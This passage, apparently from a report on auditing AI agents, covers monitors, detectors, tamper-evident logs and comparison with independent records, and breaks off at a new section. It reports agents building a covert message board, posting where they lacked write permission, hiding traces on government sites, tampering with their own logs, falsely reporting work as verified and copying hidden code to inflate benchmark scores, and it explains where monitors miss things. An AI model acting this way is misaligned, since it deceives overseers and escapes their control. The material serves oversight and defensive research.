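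METR's independence is less clear-cut. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also says that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Because of this admission, the report's counts are a better guide than its tone. Several of those counts, including the number of false transcripts, are awkward for OpenAI.

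### Two shorter cases

Outbound traffic also alerted the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, during runs from 25 to 28 July 2026. METR cites the institute's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. Traffic is a useful alarm because the network can record it independently of the agent. An investigator still needs the action log to find out which task and tool call produced it.

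Notification of the access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came months later. If the action logs were kept only briefly, they may have been deleted by then, as prompts can be, leaving the investigator with only the records of the system that the agent entered. Those records may show when someone opened the portal and which pages they saw, but not what task the agent was working on or whether it had been refused access before it got in.

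## How are large volumes of logs checked, and how well does it work?

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident and still needed a model to read most of them. A company whose staff use agents all day can produce far more, so a program has to select the runs that a person reviews. It can apply fixed rules, compare each run with a baseline of normal behaviour, pass the run's log to a language model, or search for patterns across many logs.

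### Fixed rules

A single-event rule tests one record at a time. For the email agent, an operator might write a rule that checks each record's tool name and arguments and raises an alert whenever `send_email` has a recipient outside the company. The check takes very little computation, gives the same answer every time and lets a reviewer see why the alert appeared. But Dana probably writes to suppliers every day, so most alerts would be for ordinary mail.

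A sequence rule also requires an earlier record in the same trace. For example, it might flag an attachment sent to an outside address only if the agent has already read an untrusted web page. This rule still catches the stolen contracts and doesn't flag most of Dana's correspondence. But it depends on trust labels, which many logs lack, and it fails if the agent saves the planted instruction and acts on it in another session.

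Rules find only what their writers anticipated. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) criticises Trajectory Guard, a rule-based detector, for being unable to generalise beyond its predefined patterns. In the OpenAI incident, a search for the marker at the start of the agents' messages would have exposed the message board immediately, but nobody could have written that rule before finding the board. Rules are especially useful after a discovery, when an auditor can run a new rule over all the old logs to see how far the conduct had spread.

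### Baselines of normal behaviour

To build a baseline, a program collects runs that the operator believes to be normal and records, for example, which tools the agent called and in what order. It then compares each new run with this record and raises an alert if they differ enough. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes such a detector that needs only each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls. A gateway can collect all of these, so an auditor can use the method even when the agent's prompts and reasoning are confidential.

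*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* reports that the detector TraceAegis reached an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abnormal runs that the detector finds. But TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so someone has to define normal work again for every new kind of task.

A baseline can reveal conduct that nobody thought to forbid. But it produces alerts when an honest user tries something new, and it is likely to miss harm that looks routine. The runs used to build the baseline can also contain the misconduct it is meant to detect. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages in the package store in May, so a baseline built from June's traffic might have treated those messages as normal.

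### A language model that reads the trace

A language model can evaluate an action in context. The program gives it the trace up to a certain step, usually with the user's task and a description of what counts as harm. The model returns a score or a verdict, and the program raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Such a monitor can flag a command that is described as routine maintenance but would destroy a database, even if no rule mentions that command.

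A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on what it is instructed to judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on synthetic transcripts, including some where a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and others where a tool's output contained a planted instruction. It measured how often a monitor gave a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On planted instructions, a monitor asked to judge the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.52. The same model, given the same text but asked to judge only the agent's current action, scored 0.985. The harmless runs in that test contained the same planted text, which the agent had declined to follow, so a monitor that reacted to the text could hardly distinguish them from the harmful runs.

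Monitors were much worse at timing their alerts than at flagging harmful tasks. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first alert fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. With false positives limited to 10%, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the split tasks, but even the best monitor's first alert fell in that interval only half the time. Nearly all the other alerts came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early alert still leads an auditor to the right run, but an auditor who reads only the flagged step may find nothing wrong and close the case.

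Most of the models also flagged between 28% and 48% of runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. An auditor checking the agent's conduct would treat these as false alarms, but one looking for users who reword refused requests would want to keep them. The test setting was artificial, because one model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated every tool result.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors, using 1,505 pairs of responses to the same tasks, one with misbehaviour and one without. The share of misbehaviour that a model missed ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The correlation is only moderate, and some models did worse than others on both measures, so choosing a better monitor can reduce both kinds of error before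 an operator has to trade one for the other.

If the monitor quotes its evidence, a reviewer can check it. For open safety violations, asking for quotations reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little when a misleading hint had biased an answer, perhaps because the effects were spread through the text rather than contained in a single passage.

Training a monitor on known cases can also make it worse at finding others. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of unsafe code, and its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour fell from 59% to zero. But it missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in its task. Training on all 153,581 available examples still left a miss rate of 70% for loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training. Many of the benchmark's samples are single answers, so these figures may not apply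 to long runs with tools. Even so, an operator who trains a monitor on past incidents should also test it on other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Searches across many traces

Some patterns cannot be seen in any single run. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes two tools that search for them. Docent turns an investigator's question into precise criteria, then finds and counts matching passages across many transcripts. Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses either a model or text patterns to scan transcripts for predefined problems. Both require the investigator to know what to look for.

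Hodoscope, the researchers' own tool, is for investigators who don't yet know. It works in five steps:

1. A program splits every run into individual actions.
2. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out details of the particular project.
3. Another model converts the summaries into numbers, and the program uses these to place similar actions close together on a map.
4. The program compares groups of runs, such as those of different models, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others.
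5. A person opens a few actions in each highlighted area and decides whether they are suspicious.

On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project, Hodoscope highlighted a cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been copying the missing code from the project's stored history. After the maintainers removed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost more than 12 points each.

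A monitor reading one action at a time could easily miss this, because programmers regularly consult a project's history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it called the action routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue.

In three tests, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order reached a confirmed case after an average of one, three and four actions, respectively. Random sampling took 6 to 23 times as many. These results measure how quickly a reviewer finds the first example of a problem, which is the right measure for discovery, but not the share of all cases they would find.

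Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group, because behavior that is equally common in every group does not stand out. A single bad run may still be too rare to form a cluster. Hodoscope might have found OpenAI's message board if someone had compared runs from June with runs from April, before the board existed.

Examples found in such a search can be added to a monitor's instructions, with mixed results. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt, the detection rate at 5% false positives rose from 36.3% to 43.7% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86.0% to 58.0% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on particular kinds of cheating.

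### A cheap gate before an expensive auditor

Having a model read every log is expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on the small share it flagged.

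Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, apply the same idea to agents. Before each action, their gate checks the pending tool call and the earlier trace against rules about single events and sequences of events. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead without an audit.

If a rule matches, the program calls a model to audit the action. The model receives the user's task, the matching rules and the agent's most recent records, with long tool outputs shortened. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. In live use, it would then block the action and stop the agent.

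A second use of the model replaces most of the work of writing rules by hand. The system starts with one broad rule that sends the auditor any action that could change something or send information out. An optimiser model then examines harmful runs that the system missed and harmless runs that it flagged, and proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system accepts a proposal only if it increases this score:

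J = TPR − FPR − λC/C0

TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. C is the average number of tokens used to audit a run, and C0 is that average for the starting configuration. The weight λ sets how much token use counts. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1, so cutting token use by the full starting amount would count as much as improving detection by ten percentage points.

On the 80 runs used for tuning, the starting configuration caught 47.5% of harmful runs and flagged 5.0% of harmless ones. Its token use is the baseline, so its ratio was 1 and J was 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the configuration caught 95.0% of harmful runs and flagged 7.5% of harmless ones, and its token use had fallen from 34,300 to 15,700 a run. J was then 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3, or about 0.829.

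The final test used 149 recorded runs (81 unsafe and 68 safe) from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. None of the tasks in these runs had appeared in tuning.

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate and auditor | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

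The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and raised false alarms on four runs instead of eight, but it caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. The better choice depends on the price of tokens. On these test results, J is about 0.63 for the tuned system and 0.56 for full auditing. Without the cost term, full auditing scores slightly higher, at 0.70 against 0.67.

The untuned gate sent about 80% as many actions to the auditor as full auditing did, so the actions it skipped probably don't fully explain its poor detection rate. The auditor's generic instructions probably lowered the rate too.

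Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate never sent the decisive action to the auditor. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the benchmark had logged by element number without the button's text, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but underrated their severity, so the runs were not flagged.

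### Refusals counted as detections

The headline detection rate also depends on how rejected audit requests are counted. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety filters rejected 15 of the 347 requests from the tuned system. Zhang and colleagues counted every rejection as a detection. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the system caught, 14 were counted only because of a rejection. If rejections did not count, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. The exact figure is unknown because auditing stopped at the rejection, and later verdicts might have caught some of those runs.

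Treating a refusal to audit a run as an alarm is sensible in live use, since 14 of the 15 rejected runs were unsafe. But the alert comes with no explanation, and the detection rate could change whenever the provider adjusts its filters. One refusal depended on the word "silently" in a task that asked the agent to take screenshots, and the audit went ahead once the researchers removed that word. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when commercial models would not process its attack logs.

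The test also left out many of the difficult cases. It included only runs on which the benchmark's two sets of labels agreed, and it excluded runs in which an agent attempted something unsafe without completing it. A live system would have to judge the excluded runs too.

In two further simulations, the system flagged all 20 attack runs and none of the 20 harmless ones, using over 80% fewer tokens than full auditing. But the harmless runs rarely triggered the gate, and the researchers say that later tests should include legitimate sensitive operations. The lack of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the system would avoid them in an office where people delete files and share credentials for good reasons.

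### When harmful runs are rare

More than half of the test runs were unsafe. The share should be far smaller in ordinary use, so a larger proportion of alerts would be false. If a company's agents completed 100,000 runs and 100 were harmful, the tuned system would flag about 73 of the harmful runs at its test rates. It would also flag 5.9% of the other 99,900, or about 5,894, so only about 1.2% of its alerts would be correct.

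| Rates applied to the 100,000 runs | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned system, test runs | 73 | 5,894 | 1.2% |
| Every action audited, test runs | 81 | 11,788 | 0.7% |
| Tuned system, validation runs | 78 | 24,176 | 0.3% |

The last row uses the 74 runs that Zhang and colleagues set aside to check the system before the final test. The system flagged 24.2% of the safe ones, four times the rate in the final test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless runs that were repeatedly judged suspicious.

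The 5.9% figure is uncertain because it comes from only four false alarms in 68 safe runs. The true rate for similar runs could plausibly be between about 2% and 14%, which would mean 2,000 to 14,000 false alerts in the example. Ordinary office work might produce fewer false alarms than OpenAgentSafety, whose tasks are designed to put agents in risky situations. For half of the alerts to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. A test of 68 safe runs couldn't establish a rate that low, even if it produced no false alarms. An operator would need a test of roughly 4,000 safe runs with no false alarms.

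J also has a weakness, because it treats one percentage point of detection as equal to one percentage point of false positives. In the example, the first means one more harmful run detected and the second means 999 more false alerts. An operator whose agents rarely do harm should give false positives much more weight, or set a limit on them and maximize detection within it. Pramod and colleagues recommend setting a limit, but theirs of 10% would still allow 9,990 false alerts in the example.

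Security teams have known this problem for decades as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 works and traces the formal treatment of the fallacy in security to the researcher Stefan Axelsson. It cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

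Benchmark figures look better because harmful runs are common in benchmarks. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from existing agent monitors and found that 39.4% to 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. Raising the alarm threshold would not have cleanly separated true alarms from false ones, because their scores were often similar.

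### Alerts in real companies

Snowflake, a data and software company, has published a review of 610 sessions of its own staff's use of agents that its detector had flagged for possible cyber misuse. Reviewers confirmed 21, classed 2 as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561, or 92%, were authorised engineering and security work, such as troubleshooting and permission checks.

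Just over 3% of the flagged sessions were therefore confirmed as misuse, a higher share than in the invented example but of the same order of magnitude. If all 28 unresolved sessions were misuse, the share would still be only 8%. Snowflake does not present the results as a measure of accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions for review, and the company does not say how many others it screened, so the review does not show the detector's false-positive rate or what it missed.

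The reviewers could settle most cases because they had the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome. Snowflake says the mechanics of an action and the model's confidence were poor substitutes for this context.

Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy for a faster model. When misuse is rare, high accuracy is weak evidence that a detector catches it. In the example of 100,000 runs, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

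OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produces far fewer alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company checked tens of millions of runs and sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to human reviewers, fewer than one in 10,000. Many of these came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. A team can read that many alerts carefully, but a low alert rate is useful only if the monitor isn't missing much. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything employees had separately reported, as well as other incidents. That is reassuring about conduct that people noticed, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor catches evasion, which people tend not to notice.

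### The people who read the alerts

In the example, the tuned system would send reviewers nearly 6,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 25 working weeks to review them, and some alerts would take much longer. Ndichu and colleagues describe how security analysts cope with such queues by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. Each habit creates blind spots that an attacker can exploit.

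More alerts can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. Beyond that number, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of actions, the best setting, let 42% through. These results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so they show how a longer queue could do harm but not how quickly real reviewers tire.

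Reviewers may also disagree about what they are looking for. Turan asked a model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and had each judge the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ more or less. An operator can find out by giving two people the same alerts and comparing their decisions before treating either person's judgement as correct.

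Ranking the alarms can shorten the queue. Yan and colleagues trained a program to put likely false alarms first so that reviewers could dismiss them quickly. They trained it on runs known to be safe and did not need to label the alarms. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, the program found a third more false ones than the strongest comparable method. This could save reviewers time, but the result doesn't measure how soon they reach a genuine alarm.

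Operators can also decide in advance what their reviewers should focus on. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for agents that could do more damage, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also suggests that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review novel or irreversible ones.

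None of these measures reveals what the monitor failed to flag. In the example, 27 harmful runs would remain among about 94,000 that nobody was asked to read. A reviewer who checked a random 1,000 of those would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a harmful one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known failures among the cases that people review and measuring how many they catch. An operator can test the monitor in the same way by planting harmful runs among the traces it reads. The result will apply only to the kinds of harm planted, so the operator should keep adding new kinds, including any found by searching across traces.

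## How can auditors tell whether the logs are complete and unaltered?

Programs that search logs for misconduct usually assume that the log itself is intact. Zhang and colleagues, for example, designed their auditor assuming that a malicious agent may try to leave a clean-looking trace but cannot alter events already in it. Operators need to ensure that agents cannot make such changes, because *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents altered their own traces in tests. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that operators should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. Rein adds that current models still seem bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

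An auditor needs to check whether anyone changed a record later, whether each record was true when the harness wrote it, and whether the harness recorded every event. In the email run, someone could edit the log so that the contracts appear to have gone to Priya. A record could also be unaltered but false, if the mail tool reported "sent" for a message that never left. And if the agent sent a second message by a route that the harness does not monitor, the log would be incomplete even if every record in it were unaltered and accurate.

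Cryptography can answer the question about later changes very well. It is much less help with the other two.

### Storage that only accepts additions

An append-only store lets records be added but not changed or deleted. It sits on another machine, and the harness or a separate recording program writes to it with a credential that only permits adding records. The agent should have no access to the store. Even read access is risky, because the log may contain other people's passwords and would show the agent which of its actions the operator can see.

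Many coding agents run on the user's computer, where the log may be on the same disk as the agent's work. If the system immediately sends a copy of each record elsewhere, an auditor can compare that copy with the local file.

This arrangement protects the log from the agent, but it does not cover a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker can control what the agent reads but cannot modify the harness or its store. Even under that assumption, they say, an attacker could flood the harness with events or steer the agent towards a channel that nobody logs.

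### A hash chain with three records

If the operator might have changed the log, an auditor needs to be able to detect the change from the records themselves. A hash chain makes this possible by including in each record the fingerprint, or hash, of the record before it. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened. Those from SHA-256, a widely used method, are usually written as 64 characters.

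| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent fetches supplier.example/hours | 0000 | 4b1e |
| 2 | Agent sends contracts.zip to outsider@mail.example | 4b1e | a97c |
| 3 | Agent tells Dana that it has finished | a97c | 20d5 |

A program computes each record's fingerprint from the record's content and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone changes the recipient in record 2 to Priya, the auditor who recomputes that record's fingerprint gets 61f3, but record 3 still contains the original, a97c. The auditor knows from the mismatch that someone has tampered with the log, and roughly where.

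Someone who controls the whole file could recompute everything after the change. Record 3 would then contain 61f3, and its own fingerprint would become, say, c8b2. The three records would be consistent again. An auditor could detect the forgery only by knowing from another source that the last fingerprint used to be 20d5.

The final record is also less secure than the others, even against a clumsy forger, because no later record contains its fingerprint.

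### Merkle trees

To check one record against the latest fingerprint in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link in between. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. With eight records, a program computes eight fingerprints and combines them in pairs to make four. It combines those to make two, then one, called the root.

To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, the operator gives the auditor the record and three hashes:

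1. the fingerprint of record 4;
2. the combined fingerprint of records 1 and 2;
3. the combined fingerprint of records 5 to 8.

The auditor computes the fingerprint of record 3, combines it with the three hashes in the proof, in order, and checks that the result equals the root. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other records. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million records takes twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

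The proof shows that a record is in the set. It can't show that the set contains everything that happened.

### Lodging the latest fingerprint elsewhere

Both methods work only if the auditor has a genuine fingerprint to compare with, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside party. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes chained records for agents. The chain alone would not reveal that someone had deleted a day's records and recomputed the rest. Kuan therefore proposes that a witness outside the operator's control periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. He plans to fund his work by selling such a service, so he has an interest in recommending it, but the need for a witness follows from how the chain works.

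An outside deposit also prevents an operator from showing different histories to different people. Two versions of a log can each have a valid chain, so a customer and a regulator who receive different versions cannot detect the problem from their own copies. However, only one version can match the deposited fingerprint.

The outside party could be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public ledger. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a log anchored by qualified timestamps, which EU law recognises, but offers only a plan for evaluating it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They consider this worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. They say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit.

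Deposits need to be frequent because an intruder can rewrite anything recorded since the last one. If a system logs one event a second, depositing a fingerprint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Reducing the exposure to ten seconds would cost $22.95 on the cheaper network for the same number of events. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures are only a guide.

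### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines all of these methods. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because of privacy and contractual restrictions.

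The recorder chains these records and groups them into batches of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. It then computes a fingerprint for the batch from the root of that tree and the previous batch's fingerprint:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of the current tree, Rₜ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous batch, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the program joins the values before hashing them. Only Rₜ and a reference to the previous deposit go to the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one refers to a fingerprint that matches no surviving batch.

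The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how many of the ten changes each version of the system detected.

| Protection | Edited record | Deleted record | Reordered records | Second version of the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash chain | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
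| Chain, trees and outside deposit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed the edit and the deletion at the last event, as expected. The Merkle trees caught both because the recorder had already sealed the last batch. A log of 10,000 events divides exactly into batches of 100, but a live log would usually end with an unfinished batch, whose events wouldn't yet have this protection.

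These results confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but they don't show how often it would catch a real intruder. The simulated edits evidently did not include recomputing the later fingerprints, because otherwise the chain alone would have missed every edit. Sealed batches also help only if the intruder cannot replace the stored roots, which is another reason to keep them elsewhere.

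The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. It therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper says it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals. Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to seal a batch and sign the deposit, but even that is a small delay for an agent that waits seconds for its model.

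A program generated the test events from eight types of tool call, in proportions based on public documentation. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real traces from a coding agent, with only 38 events in total, and found a similar pattern of costs. They did not compare the system with signed logs or timestamping services, so the tests don't show that a blockchain is better than these simpler options.

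### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a system that examines each tool call before it runs. The system allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, then records the decision. Each record is part of a hash chain and carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key, so someone without the secret key cannot rebuild the chain convincingly. An auditor should ask where the operator keeps the secret key, since an intruder who obtains it can sign forged records.

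The main results for AEGIS concern blocking harmful calls, not the log. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen by the researchers and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. This figure covers the whole check, including sending the call to a separate service and testing it against the rules, so it is not comparable with the Flight Recorder's 47.6 microseconds. The paper gives no storage figure and reports no test in which anyone tampered with the log.

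*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives AEGIS's records its highest integrity rating because of the signatures and the chain. The paper presents the results as evidence that such logging is feasible, not that it makes agents safe.

An auditor should also check which fields a fingerprint covers. In the code that Yuan and colleagues print for building the chain, the fingerprint covers the record's identifier, the agent's identifier, the tool call, the time and the previous fingerprint, but not the decision or the reviewer's approval. Unless the tool-call field contains them, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" in the database and the chain would still be valid. The published code may differ from the printed listing, but an auditor can test which fields are covered by editing one at a time in a test copy and running the verifier.

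Shah and Kathrotia point out that both systems focus on tool calls and do not record compaction or the merging of memories. Shah and Kathrotia's own transfer records cover these two operations.

### Genuine records can still be false or missing

A hash function produces a valid fingerprint for any text, true or false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents placed false results in their transcripts, and hash-chaining those transcripts would have preserved the false results. Hashing would likewise preserve an agent's false statements about its work. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites an OpenAI system card in which a model marked an equation as "computed and verified" although it knew that this was untrue. In the paper's experiments, agents continued to misreport their actions even when the researchers showed them the true activity log.

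The log should record who supplied each field. If the harness records a test program's output directly, the agent has fewer chances to misstate it. But this works only while the harness is sound. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an intruder controls the machine, nobody can trust new entries, although earlier ones remain protected.

An outside deposit shows only that a record existed by the time of the deposit. It doesn't establish when the recorded event happened, because someone could have written a false record an hour before the deposit.

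Completeness is even harder to verify. If records are numbered in order, a gap in the sequence shows that one was removed, but an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not attempt to guarantee completeness, and AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the software it monitors.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that later work could run the recorder, the program that tool calls pass through, in a protected area of the processor. That area would issue a signed statement of which code it is running, so an outsider could check that the operator had not modified or disabled the recorder. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but any action that did not pass through it would still be missing from the log.

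### Comparing the log with independent records

The best way to look for missing or false records is to compare the agent's log with records that the agent did not produce.

Operating-system records show which programs ran and which files they opened. The most useful come from the kernel, the core of the operating system, because every ordinary program relies on it to open files or use the network. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that collects such records on computing clusters and sends them to a separate verifier. This system is called AEGIS but is unrelated to the tool-call firewall of the same name.

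The security company Sysdig says that the kernel registers about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The figure comes from Sysdig's own product announcement, which doesn't give the number of agents or sessions it covers. A single command to test a program can start dozens of processes, so the ratio doesn't show that agents are hiding actions. The auditor has to trace each process back through the ones that started it and look for any that lead to the agent but not to a logged tool call.

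Network records show when a machine contacted an address and how much data it sent, but usually not the content, because most traffic is encrypted. Auditors can use these records to see that an agent uploaded 40 megabytes during a task that needed only a few searches, but they need another source to find out what it uploaded.

Destination records come from the service the agent used, such as a mail server or website. They can show the effect of a request that looks harmless from the agent's side. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki) reports about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on a little-used German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents appear to have had permission to read the web but not to write on it. An action log that described their requests as web lookups would have looked normal, but the wiki's edit history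 recorded the new text. Outsiders used that history to reconstruct deleted pages.

The outsiders' reconstruction is incomplete because the wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, another site saved only those over 100, and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. The outsiders also could not see the agents' reasoning, so their account of what the agents were trying to do is a best guess.

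An independent record is useful only if the agent could not alter it. In the July incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's package store, so the store's own logs would have been a weak check on what those agents did there, and logs from the surrounding network would have been a stronger one.

### What a mismatch can mean

To compare two logs, an auditor matches events by a shared identifier where one exists, and otherwise by account, destination and time. The auditor has to search in both directions, because starting only from the agent's log would confirm that its entries are real but wouldn't reveal any that are missing.

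Sysdig's chief technology officer says that a mismatch between what an agent reports and what it does amounts to a "detection". Such a mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but many have ordinary causes.

| Mismatch | Possible evasion | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event appears only in the independent record | The agent used a channel that the harness does not record | A person or another program used the same account, or the harness crashed before saving the event | Which process and credential produced the event |
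| An event appears only in the agent's log | The result is false | The request failed on the way, a stored copy answered it, or the service has deleted its records | Whether the file, message or payment exists |
| Both logs have the event, but the details differ | The agent or a tool misdescribed the action | The harness shortened the arguments, or the service redirected the request | The full request and the service's own copy |
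| The order differs | Someone added a record later | The two clocks disagree | The time of an event that both logs certainly share |

Suppose an agent can send mail from Dana's account, and its action log shows one sent message while the mail server shows two. The agent might have sent the second, but Dana may have written it herself while the agent was working. If the agent has its own credential for sending mail as Dana, the auditor can use the server's log to tell who sent it. If they share a password, the auditor may have to ask Dana.

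Even a forensic investigation sometimes cannot establish whether an agent hid its activity on purpose. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* describes an analysis by the security firm Asymmetric Security, published on 1 October 2026. It found that OpenAI's agents had used private accounts and temporary email inboxes that obscured their activity on government websites. The firm could not determine whether the agents meant to hide it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that restrictions imposed during a test exercise might also explain the behaviour.

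Comparison can also roughly measure how complete a log is. If an auditor picks 300 messages at random from the mail server's record for the agent's credential and finds all of them in the action log, then probably less than 1% of the messages in that record are missing from the log. METR used a similar method when it traced messages from the agents' board back to transcripts. The estimate applies only to events that the independent source records. A mail server's records can show that the log includes nearly all the agent's emails, but they don't cover files that the agent copied to another folder.

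## Does auditing change how agents behave and what they record?

Comparing an agent's log with independent records shows how much of its conduct the log captured, but an agent that expects this check may behave differently. In the July incident, many of OpenAI's agents already had their flags but kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained the flags. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) ask when random audits lead such agents to follow the rules and when they mainly lead them to hide their conduct better.

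### The Gans and Holden model

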